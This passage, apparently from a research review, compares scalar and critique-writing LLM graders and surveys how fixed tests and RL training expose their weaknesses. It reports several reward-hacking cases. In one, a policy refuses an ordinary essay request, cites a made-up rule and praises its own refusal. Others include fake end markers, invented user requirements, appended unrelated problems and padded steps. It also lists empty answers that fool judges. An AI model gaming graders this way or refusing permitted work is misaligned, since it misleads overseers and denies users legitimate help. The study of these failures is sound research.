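Here p(x) is the probability that the judge assigns to each possible score *x*. If it assigns 30% to a 6, 60% to a 7 and 10% to an 8, the expected score is 6.8. Another answer may also have 7 as its most likely score but an expected score of 7.1, and the policy can learn from the difference. The expected score is less useful if the judge has already settled on a score in its reasoning, since it may then put nearly all the probability on that score.

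According to *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), judges that compare answers are now usually trained by reinforcement learning on correct verdicts. The judge writes a critique and a verdict, and gets a reward if the verdict matches the label. This works well for maths problems, where few wrong arguments lead to the right number. But a random guess between two answers is right half the time, and when it is, the algorithm reinforces whatever critique came before it.

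*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a right verdict with poor reasons. A user asked for ads for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human experts preferred the second of two answers, partly because the first never named the game and broke the limit. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. o3 gave three of the experts' four reasons, while o3-mini gave none and praised the answer's emoji and clear labels. A training method that rewards only verdicts would reward both critiques equally.

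Both papers respond by rewarding the critique as well. EnGRICH turns human critiques into lists of key points and trains a second model to write such lists for new pairs. It then counts how many points the judge's critique covers correctly (*m*), omits (*u*) or gets wrong (*e*):

critique score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. This score adds to the reward only when the verdict is right, so a judge can't make up for wrong verdicts with thorough critiques. Human critiques were available for only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs. For the rest, the judge's reward depended on a model's prediction of what a good critique would mention.

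### Four uses of a critique

A critique can serve four purposes, and one that serves one of them well may fail at another.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the grader writes a critique as private reasoning before giving a score. Nobody has to read the critique, so it could be clumsy or incomplete without harm as long as the score improves.

An examiner who uses several criteria needs a reason for each mark. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges of summaries assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing. In a stricter version, the judge writes short notes on each criterion, quoting the source. It can't change the notes afterwards and must set the marks from them alone. Here each reason has to support its own mark, so confusing accuracy with fluency is an error even when the overall verdict is good.

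Comments for a human overseer have to reveal what influenced the grader. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested this by attaching false labels to pairs of answers. When comparing two pieces of creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku, a small 2024 model, chose the first 71 percentage points more often when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950 than when the dates were reversed. Its written reasons never mentioned the dates, so an overseer who read only those reasons would have seen no sign of a problem.

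Revision advice, whether for a writer or a model being trained, succeeds if the next draft is better. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares several ways to reward a critic for such advice. One has a judge rate the critique itself on qualities such as being specific and constructive. Another has a judge compare only the original and revised answers, giving 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if the two are about equal and 0 if it is worse. The second method seems closer to what a writer wants, but it depends on the judge's preferences. If the judge favours long answers, the critic will be rewarded for advising more detail, whether or not the detail improves the answer.

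The same text can serve more than one of these purposes. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, notes that a critique can include a score, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. But evidence that critiques make scores more accurate doesn't show that the critiques would inform an overseer or help a writer.

### Would critiques make a grader harder to fool?

The case for critiques starts with the fact that a grader has to describe an answer to critique it. A scalar grader can give a padded answer a high score because padded answers resemble the ones people preferred. A grader that has to describe the third paragraph is more likely to detect that it repeats the second, and the score then depends partly on that description. Tim's streaming bill is an example, although the fault there was an arithmetic mistake rather than a surface feature.

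Writing a critique also gives the grader more computation before it scores. Liu and colleagues' most thorough judges wrote an average of 982 tokens (words or parts of words) before scoring, and their least thorough wrote 43. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the most thorough judges reached 89.3 and the least thorough 79.9. If a grader relies on length because that takes less computation than checking the content, then more computation should reduce that reliance.

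The third argument is that people can inspect a critique. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) criticises scalar graders for their single opaque output. A developer who sees o3-mini praising emoji in a critique knows what to fix. EnGRICH shows that developers can also train the critique directly.

Sceptics can reply that the critique is still converted to a score, and normally only the score reaches the policy. Writing a critique first may delay the loss of information, but it doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of reward hacking, describe every grader as a form of lossy compression. They call traits such as verbosity "survivor features" because they still affect the score after much else has been lost.

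The critique may also justify a mark that the grader reached in some other way. Marioriyad and colleagues asked their judges to choose before giving a reason, so the reason could not have affected the choice. Putting the critique first removes that problem, but one verdict may already be more likely when the grader starts writing. Some training data encourages graders to justify a mark already reached. For MuseCritic, Gemini 3 Pro was given the experts' scores when it wrote the example critiques, so the grader learned from critiques that explain a known mark. When DeepSeek's researchers gave their judge the right verdict in advance, it sometimes cut the critique short.

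Finally, a language model that reads an answer closely may also accept the answer's claims about itself without checking them. The ad that o3-mini preferred had a heading stating that its slogans were under 100 characters, and o3-mini gave the ad credit for that heading without counting the characters. Tapwal and colleagues found that wordy or confident presentation could shift both the verdict and the reasons, even between identical summaries. Liu and colleagues had to add a rule against manipulative answers to their judges' instructions because policies in their early experiments had started to write them.

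Researchers can test the two cases by building a scalar grader and a critique-based grader from the same language model, then padding a set of answers without improving them. If critiques help, the padding should raise the critique-based grader's scores less than the scalar grader's, and the critiques should list the padding as a flaw. If the sceptics are right, both graders' scores will rise by about the same amount, and the critiques will list thoroughness as a strength.

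## Whether critique-based graders resist surface features in fixed tests

In a fixed test, researchers alter a set of answers and compare a grader's verdicts on the original and altered versions, without training a policy. The same model seems less sensitive to padding when it grades with written reasoning than without it, but padding still affects its verdicts. Written reasoning also makes its grading of some empty answers much worse.

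### An exam scorer built from LLM judges

Acuity Insights, a Canadian testing company, runs a 30-question situational judgment test that asks students what they would do in difficult situations. In one scenario, two friends lead a group project and clash over a strict schedule. LLM judges check each answer for features the question calls for, such as a way of resolving the conflict. A regression fitted to human marks then turns those features into a score from 1 to 5.

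In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, Cole Walsh and Rodica Ivan altered 545 answers and had the system rescore them. The last column shows Cohen's d, the change in score in standard deviations.

| Alteration | Average words | Average score | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill under test | 62 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
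| Scenario restated | 96 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock sentence added | 66 | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | 54 | 2.38 | −0.62 |
| Answer moved to a question on a different skill | 54 | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Repeating an answer lowered its score, whereas Ravindran and Choi found that repetition raised scores by almost a full point with an older kind of scorer. The design probably explains much of this, since a judge that checks whether an answer proposes a way to resolve a conflict is unlikely to give more credit when the proposal appears twice.

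The stock sentence, typical of what candidates memorise for these tests, was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." Adding it raised scores by 0.17 points on average and reduced their standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, while the two useless additions left the standard deviation at about 1.15. Weak answers therefore probably gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence, so we don't know how much several would add.

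They also tested spelling and vocabulary. Random changes to as many as 30% of the characters hardly affected the scores. When they had a language model rewrite the answers at different reading levels, the scores rose almost steadily with reading level, from 2.89 for the simplest versions to 3.22 for the most complex. They describe the differences as very small or negligible, but that gap is twice the gain from the stock sentence. Some of it may reflect lost content, because the simplest versions were also a little shorter.

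The system penalised off-topic answers heavily, but it gave the lowest score to only 35% of the answers about a different skill and 13% of those about the same skill. Answers moved to another question on the same skill averaged 2.38, compared with 3.11 on the right question, so a student who reused a memorised answer about teamwork might still get some credit.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that critiques make a grader more robust. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that developed the system, and they did not run a scalar grader on the same answers. The specific features the judges check for may explain the robustness better than anything the judges write. The test also excludes writing quality by design, so an essay exam could not simply copy it.

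### Scalar graders and polished wrong answers

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested scalar graders on answers that look good but contain a flaw. Its benchmark has 1,203 pairs, each with an honest answer and a flawed one. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers drafted or revised the questions and honest answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each honest answer to introduce one flaw, such as an invented authority, a missing step in the reasoning or the removal of a necessary caveat. The rewrites were almost the same length as the originals, so a grader could not do well or badly just by scoring longer answers higher. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

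Eight open scalar graders preferred the honest answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs. Each grader's results varied greatly with the type of flaw. GRM-Llama-3.2 was right every time on one type of faulty reasoning, but only 21% of the time when the flawed answer was missing its caveats. Larger graders weren't reliably better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, while one with 3 billion averaged 82.8%.

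The proposed repair, also called HARVE, relies on the fact that a scalar grader's score is a weighted sum, r = zᵀW. The researchers collect pairs in which the grader wrongly prefers the flawed answer. For each type of flaw, they average the difference between the two answers' lists of numbers (z), which gives a direction that the grader mistakes for quality. They then remove those directions from the weights:

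W_new = W − αPW

P picks out the part of W that lies along the directions, and α controls how strongly to correct it. The rest of the network stays the same, so the repair needs no retraining.

HARVE raised the graders' accuracy on the types of flaw it targeted by an average of 21.1 percentage points according to the paper's text, or about 24 according to its results table. Liu, Bo and colleagues also state that all eight graders improved on the other types, but their table shows that three got slightly worse. They also tried removing only a general style direction, estimated by comparing the longest and shortest good answers. This didn't help on average, so there seems to be no single "style" setting that a developer can turn off. A developer who uses HARVE needs examples of each trick, much as Pearson needs examples of each new template.

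The same graders were also tested on the hard section of RM-Bench, which measures whether a grader can ignore style. In this section, the better answer is plain and the worse one has more elaborate formatting and detail. On chat questions, the eight graders chose the better answer only 30% of the time on average, well below the 50% expected from guessing. HARVE raised this to 46%. These results show that scalar graders are swayed by surface features, but neither test included a critique-based grader for comparison.

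### Judges that accept an empty answer

LLM judges can fail on much cruder inputs. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and one of ten student answers with no content, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Thought process:". The judge had to decide whether the two answers matched, so the correct verdict was always no. The researchers had noticed the problem when a policy in training started to give replies like these.

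Across five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 81% of the empty answers, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Even o1 accepted 37% in its worst case. The prompt allowed only "YES" or "NO" as output, so most of the judges graded without writing a critique, although o1 reasons privately before it replies.

Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of one model, Qwen2.5. The smallest was rarely fooled, but it judged real answers very poorly. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had the best balance of accuracy and robustness, and the two largest were fooled more often than those. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a large model tends to solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution, instead of the student's, with the correct answer. In support of this, the 72-billion-parameter model accepted 88% of empty answers on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems,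 but none when the researchers removed the question from the prompt.

They then asked four judges to reason step by step before deciding, and took each judge's majority verdict from five attempts. The table shows the percentage of empty answers that each judge accepted, first without reasoning and then with it. The three maths sets range from easy (GSM8K) to very hard (AIME).

| Judge | All five sets | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
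|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13 → 40 | 13 → 88 | 22 → 52 | 4 → 4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67 → 51 | 88 → 96 | 79 → 81 | 54 → 38 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 → 42 | 79 → 78 | 86 → 43 | 82 → 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81 → 69 | 83 → 97 | 88 → 83 | 89 → 57 |

Three of the four judges accepted fewer empty answers overall when they reasoned. But every judge still accepted at least 40% of them, and Qwen2.5 7B went from rejecting most empty answers on GSM8K to accepting most of them. The vote is unlikely to explain that jump, because the judge's single verdict was already its most probable one.

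When they reasoned step by step, all four judges accepted fewer empty answers as the problems got harder. This fits the suspicion that judges solve the problem themselves. On an easy problem, a judge would reach the correct answer, match it to the reference and accept the empty answer. On an olympiad problem, it would often reach a different answer and reject the empty one. If so, the judge's reasoning may be sound maths that has nothing to do with the student's work.

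*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes a similar failure. Its grader rejected more than 90% of empty or manipulative answers, but when given only the word "solution", it sometimes constructed a correct justification from the reference material.

Zhao and colleagues addressed this by adding training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. One fragment was "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average". They then trained Qwen2.5 7B on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary graded answers. The resulting judge, Master-RM, accepted only 0.1% of the empty answers and agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did.

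Most of the improvement, however, came from the ordinary training data. A judge trained from the same model on the 160,000 answers alone accepted 1.1% of empty answers, compared with 12.6% for the original model. Adding the fragments mainly lowered the worst-case rate, from 11.5% to 2.9%. Master-RM, the judge that best resisted empty answers in this study, outputs only "YES" or "NO" and writes no critique.

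Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on similar tricks in November 2026, and some still accepted them. Qwen2.5 7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of their maths problems, compared with 24% on the MATH set in Zhao and colleagues' main test. The problems and prompts differed, so we can't infer much from a judge's resistance to one trick in one test about how it will do elsewhere. A newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, accepted essentially only one of the 14 tricks, and the small specialised judge xVerify almost never accepted any.

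Specialised training doesn't always make a judge harder to fool. R1-Distill-Verifier accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, while the model it was trained from accepted it on 13%. The specialised judge was still more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% compared with 93.3%.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Some recent models can either reason before replying or answer directly, which makes it easier to compare the two fairly. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used three small Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters to choose the better answer in each pair. They kept the prompts the same and changed only whether reasoning was on. To test the effect of padding, they had another model lengthen the worse answer in each pair.

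The 4-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts on 83.5% of these pairs with reasoning and 73.9% without it. This is the most direct evidence that reasoning helps a judge resist padding. But a more confident judge will change its verdicts less often whatever the researchers add, so part of the difference may be unrelated to length.

Another of their tests helps to separate the two effects. They added an irrelevant sentence, for example that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter:

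| Questions | Alteration | Consistency without reasoning | Consistency with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult chat | Irrelevant sentence | 84.1% | 89.1% |
| Difficult chat | Padding | 59.5% | 71.9% |
| Maths and code | Irrelevant sentence | 84.4% | 96.6% |
| Maths and code | Padding | 88.3% | 95.1% |

On maths and code, padding was about as harmless as an irrelevant sentence, so reasoning seems to have made the judge steadier in general. On difficult chat questions, padding lowered consistency by 25 percentage points more than the irrelevant sentence did without reasoning, and by 17 points more with reasoning. Reasoning seems to have removed about a third of the specific effect of padding. This estimate is rough because the padding test used only questions with checkable answers.

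Reasoning also made the judges more accurate on unaltered answers, especially in maths and code. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, tested Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks and also found that reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where a judge can check the steps. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes made the verdicts worse because the judge started to consider irrelevant things. This weakens the case for critiques, because developers rely on learned graders most for requests that have no checkable answer.

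Comparisons between different models can make reasoning look more useful than it is. *Think Twice* (2025) reports RM-Bench scores of 70.9 for a scalar grader with 70 billion parameters and 83.9 for a reasoning grader with 32 billion. The two graders were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. In addition, 57% of RM-Bench is maths or code, according to the list of questions in *RM-R1* (2025). The reasoning grader could have gained much of its lead by checking calculations while still being influenced by style in chat.

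### Comparisons on student work

Stahl, Biermann and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison on the ASAP essays in *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation*. They asked a language model for a score alone, or for a score together with feedback or an explanation, in either order. Scoring improved when the model did both tasks. But the rubric may have caused the improvement, because the prompts that also asked for feedback included it, while the score-only prompt gave just the range of possible marks.

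In a later study of graduate students' essays, *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), having the model write its comments before its scores made little difference. It changed the scores about as much as running the model again with more randomness did.

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, used newer models to mark 900 conversations in which students explained their answers to maths questions. Frohn works for Khan Academy, which runs the assessment. The models judged each student against two or three criteria, and Frohn compared their decisions with the majority view of three human raters.

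| Kappa by amount of reasoning | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.701 | 0.713 |
| Low | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Medium | 0.743 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.782 |
| High | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.771 |

Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. For the two smaller GPT models, a little reasoning was worse than none, and a lot was about as good as none. Frohn also cites a 2025 study by Yoshida in which two small reasoning models marked TOEFL essays less accurately than a model without reasoning, partly because they were too generous.

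None of these comparisons keeps everything except the critique the same:

| Comparison | Same model? | What else differed | Surface features tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues | Yes | Amount of computation | Padding |
| *Reasoning Is Not Free* | Yes | Amount of computation | None directly |
| Frohn | Yes | Amount of computation | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Prompt, five votes, computation | Empty answers |
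| Stahl and colleagues | Yes | Rubric, computation | None |
| *Think Twice* | No | Size, training, computation | Style, through RM-Bench |

Researchers can partly correct for the extra computation that reasoning uses by letting the judge vote several times without reasoning. When Jayarao and colleagues gave their largest judge three such votes, its accuracy on difficult chat questions rose only from 60.1% to 61.7%. With reasoning, it reached 78.8% and used less than twice the computation of a single verdict without reasoning.

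Frohn's results were less consistent. Seven votes raised GPT-5.4 only from 0.701 to 0.714, and a little reasoning was both cheaper and better. But GPT-5.4 Nano did better with seven votes (0.761) than at any level of reasoning. These checks used unaltered answers, so they don't show whether extra votes would protect a judge from padding as much as reasoning does.

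## What happens when a policy is trained against each kind of grader

A grader can do well on every fixed test and still have a weakness that shows up only when a policy trains against it.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Researchers had often seen training against a learned grader go wrong, but measuring the damage was expensive because people would have had to judge answers from every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) replaced the people with a fixed scalar grader, the gold judge. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller scalar graders on those labels, optimised policies against the smaller graders, and checked the results with the gold judge.

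The training judge's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain = d(α − β log d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, a measure of how differently the two write. α controls how fast the gain grows at first, and β controls how soon it starts to shrink. Setting the slope of the curve to zero shows that the gain peaks when *d* is about 37% of the value at which the gain falls back to zero, but a developer who watches only the training judge's score cannot see that peak.

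Gao and colleagues found that α and β changed smoothly with the size of the training judge, so they could predict the gold score a policy would reach. But *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* summarises their result as a failure that persisted regardless of the training judge's size or how much data it learned from. They also tried a KL penalty, which subtracts more points the further the policy moves from where it started. At a given distance, the penalty raised the training judge's score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

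The pattern also appears without a separate grader. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained policies directly on people's preferences.

### Judges without reasoning

All of Gao's graders were scalar. The most thorough comparison with critique-based graders comes from Liu and colleagues, who used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained non-reasoning judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and reasoning judges from only the three smaller sizes because a 14-billion-parameter one would have taken too much compute to run. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B as policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps, or about 120 hours. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

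Most policies trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually got the maximum score of 9 from it. Their gold scores rose and then fell with judges of every size, though larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak. Liu and colleagues also tried four strengths of KL penalty with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the policy hacked the judge every time.

### Judges that reason first

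Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also got nearly the maximum score from their training judge. But their gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. With the smallest reasoning judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, the policies' gold scores eventually fell, though less severely than with the non-reasoning judge of the same size.

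When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to refuse the task, cite a made-up rule against that particular request, and praise its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. One request it refused was for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, which no real usage policy would forbid. The scores alone would have been strong evidence for reasoning judges.

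The gold judge gave that refusal a 9. Its instructions told it to check for answers written to manipulate the score, and it reasoned at length before scoring. But in that reasoning it treated the invented rule as real, called the refusal correct and found nothing manipulative in the answer. Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions several times, even adding warnings about this specific trick, and the judge still missed it.

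So the policy had hacked both judges. The written reasoning repeated the answer's false claims about itself instead of exposing the trick, as sceptics of critiques would expect. The trick also had little to do with quality of expression, so a judge that ignored length, vocabulary and layout could still be fooled.

It also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. The refusing Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close to two much stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on hard technical prompts.

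Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers. This policy did better on the hard prompts, scoring 86.2%, almost level with o3's 86.8%. It scored 90.8% on creative writing. Its answers included fake signs that the text had ended, repeated self-praise and requirements that the user had never set. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own, which counted against the other answer. For hard prompts, the benchmark instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer and explain its assessment before giving a verdict, so a written critique did not prevent this either.

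The Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues suggest the difference comes from the original models, but they did not test this.

### Why agreement did not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which for numerical scores works much like quadratic weighted kappa. Multiplied by 100, the results were:

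| Judge | Reasoning | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B with rubrics | None | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B | Long, imitated | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 14B | None | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B | Medium, imitated | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning, worse than with long |
| 8B | Learned without imitation | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B | Long, imitated | 85.9 | Kept rising |
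| 4B | Learned without imitation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B | Short, imitated | 79.9 | Worst hacking of the three reasoning lengths |

A developer who chose a judge by its agreement, as test makers do when they validate an essay scorer, would pick the one at the top of the table. Policies trained against that judge hacked it, and their gold scores fell. The 4-billion-parameter judge that imitated long reasoning had lower agreement than either 14-billion-parameter judge, yet the gold scores of policies trained against it kept rising. The gap between 85.9 and 85.1 is even more striking, because those two judges started from the same model and differed in whether they had imitated the gold judge's reasoning.

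One likely reason is that the 738 answers came from the same collection as the judges' training data, and none came from a policy trained for hundreds of steps to get high scores from the judge.

### Imitation, length of reasoning and rubrics

Liu and colleagues trained some reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without first having them imitate the gold judge. Policies hacked these judges in much the same way as they had hacked judges without reasoning, so reasoning before scoring was not enough to prevent hacking.

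The amount of reasoning mattered too. The judges with the shortest reasoning gave policies high scores sooner, and the hacking was worse than with judges that wrote about 200 tokens. The judges with the longest reasoning produced the policies with the highest gold scores. However, all three versions had learned from reasoning the gold judge wrote, at three levels of effort, so the long-reasoning judge had more of the gold judge's reasoning to copy as well as more tokens to reason in.

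Liu and colleagues also tested whether some of the gold judge's thinking could help a judge that doesn't reason. They had the gold judge write a rubric for each prompt and gave it to the 14-billion-parameter judge, both during the judge's training and when it graded the policy. The rubrics raised agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 for the original Qwen3 model and from 87.8 to 89.7 for the trained judge, but policies still hacked the trained judge. Good criteria don't help if the judge can't tell whether an answer meets them. The experiment did not test rubrics with a reasoning judge.

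Finally, they used the original Qwen3 4B model as a reasoning judge with no further training. It quickly gave the policies higher scores, but their gold scores improved very little.

### What the judges inherited from the gold judge

Imitation may have made such a difference because the gold judge's reasoning taught the smaller judges to assess answers better, for example by checking each part of a request. It may also have passed on the gold judge's blind spots. If a smaller judge learns to accept an invented rule that the gold judge also accepts, a policy that fools one will usually fool the other. The gold score will then keep rising, and the experiment will look like a success.

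The refusals show that the second explanation is at least partly right about the end of training. The first may still be right about the earlier, slower improvement, when the policies could have been writing better answers. We can't tell, because Liu and colleagues do not report when the refusals began, and no humans graded answers from different stages of training.

The Arena-Hard results complicate the second explanation, because GPT-4.1 was vulnerable even though the judges had not imitated its reasoning. This suggests that different language models share some of these weaknesses. If so, a policy could learn to exploit them by training against a judge that had imitated any capable model, and a gold judge from another company might not detect the problem.

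The judges without reasoning failed in a way that was easier to manage. A developer who was checking the gold score would have seen it fall and could have stopped training near the peak. The same developer would have kept training against the reasoning judge and ended up with a model that refuses to write essays.

A cleaner experiment would have the judges imitate one model, use an unrelated model as the gold judge, and have people read a sample of the answers. It would also need a judge that imitates equally long reasoning with the useful content removed, to show whether any difference comes from the content or the extra computation.

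### Written reasons when a program checks the answers

In maths, researchers can use a program as the gold judge. It compares the final answer with the known solution, so a persuasive argument can't get a wrong answer accepted. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained three graders from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first gave only a final "Yes" or "No". The second marked every step as correct or incorrect before its verdict, and the third did the same but also wrote its reasons for each mark. They then used each grader to train a 7-billion-parameter policy.

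In a first version, the policies could structure their answers however they liked. They soon learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated one they could already solve. The graders judged the added problem and passed the whole answer. Accuracy on the actual problems fell almost to zero.

Rahman and colleagues stopped this with a few formatting rules. An answer had to contain exactly one final result, with nothing after it, or it got no reward. Both versions are summarised here, along with the graders' scores on ProcessBench, a fixed test of finding the first mistake in a solution:

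| What the grader writes | ProcessBench score | When training failed without format rules | Policy's accuracy with format rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Not reported | Around step 400 | 33.5% |
| Mark for each step | 67.5 | Within 50–100 steps | 34.0% |
| Reasons and mark for each step | 65.7 | Within 50–100 steps | 41.1% |

Without the rules, the grader that wrote reasons failed much sooner than the one that wrote only a verdict. Rahman and colleagues do not explain why. Perhaps a grader that works through an answer in order reaches the added problem last, so that problem is the most recent in its context when it gives its verdict.

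With the rules, the same grader produced the best policy, by about seven percentage points. This is the best evidence so far that written reasons can help in training, because all three graders came from the same model and a program measured the result. The grader that gave reasons had done slightly worse on ProcessBench than the one that only marked steps, so the fixed test again did not predict which grader would train the better policy.

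The size of the advantage is less certain. The accuracies in the table are averages over three sets of competition problems, two of which have only 30 problems each. On a wider group of six sets, the policy trained with reasons scored 47.4% and the one trained with marks alone scored 44.1%. Rahman and colleagues also trained a policy with the known answers as its reward, and it scored 43.9%.

The grader that wrote reasons also used more computation, and it worked on problems whose steps it could check. The improvement would not carry over easily to requests for advice or creative writing, and neither would the formatting rules, since a sympathetic reply has no equivalent to the requirement of exactly one boxed number.

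### Longer and shorter answers

We learn a lot about hacking from Liu's experiments but little about surface features, because the paper does not track how long the answers became or describe how the policies fooled the non-reasoning judges. The most direct comparison on length comes from *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which trained a chatbot to be an empathetic companion.

Two graders were trained on the same preferences between replies: WorldPM, a scalar grader with 72 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter grader that reasoned about what the user needed before choosing. WorldPM was correct on 98.0% of the test pairs and the reasoning grader on 93.3%, but a pair counted as correct for the reasoning grader only if it chose the preferred reply in both orders.

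The policy quickly learned that WorldPM, the scalar grader, gave long replies higher scores, and its replies grew until they reached the maximum length. The policy trained against the reasoning grader didn't do this. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to their training data, where they had kept only high-scoring replies as the preferred ones, and these were usually longer. Both graders had learned from that data, but only the scalar grader seems to have used length as a shortcut for judging quality.

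But the two graders differed in more than reasoning. The reasoning grader compared each reply with a good reference reply and gave a pass or fail, whereas WorldPM could score a reply on its own with any number. Zhang and colleagues tested these differences by giving WorldPM reference replies, then adding pass-or-fail rewards. Each change delayed the drift towards long replies, with reference replies moving its start from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Neither seems to have prevented the drift, which suggests that reasoning also made some difference.

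The policy trained with the reasoning grader was also trained against a second grader, which scored whether a reply sounded human. People rarely answer a friend with several pages of text, so the second grader may have kept the replies short. They did not rule out this third difference as an explanation.

That second grader shows how reasoning can fail when a grader sees too little. Zhang and colleagues built two versions that reasoned before deciding. One read only the reply, and the other also read the conversation before it. They tested both on replies that an earlier policy had used to fool a prompted language model. The reply-only version recognised 90.6% of these as machine-written, compared with 31.3% for the other. But when they used the reply-only version in training, the policy learned to write natural-sounding replies that made no sense in context, so they could use only the version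 that read the conversation.

Reasoning graders can also prefer long answers, so the drift in Echo-N1 is not limited to scalar graders. One team developing a large reasoning model found that its generative graders favoured length regardless of the quality of the reasoning. The team varied the length of the graders' training examples and added examples to expose the bias, but such precautions often failed once policy training began. It therefore monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the grader whenever the policy started to exploit the bias.

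ScalePRM describes a similar case. In one experiment, the reward came from the grader that wrote reasons, with 60% based on its final verdict and 40% on the share of steps it marked as correct. The policy learned to split simple operations into more and more steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, when it spread single additions over several lines.

For example, with invented numbers, a failed solution with one wrong step out of 19 gets 0.4 × 18/19, or about 0.379. If the policy spreads the same work over 39 steps, still with one wrong, the solution gets about 0.390. The difference is tiny, but GRPO compares solutions only with others in the same group. If the other 15 solutions all get 0.379, the padded one is reinforced as strongly as if it had been the only correct solution.

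When another reward formula divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, the policy did the opposite and put its whole solution into a single step. The written reasons did not prevent either trick. Rahman and colleagues found that the grader had trouble assessing very long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so padding also made its critiques less reliable.

### When a grader prefers short answers

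*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training with a value network can also make answers shorter. Some reinforcement learning methods use such a network, called a "critic", to predict how likely an answer is to succeed. It outputs a number, like any scalar grader, and doesn't write a critique.

Li and colleagues used the predictions of a value network trained on checked maths answers as the only reward. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, the network scored the correct one higher 96% of the time. But among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, it tended to score longer ones lower (correlation −0.43).

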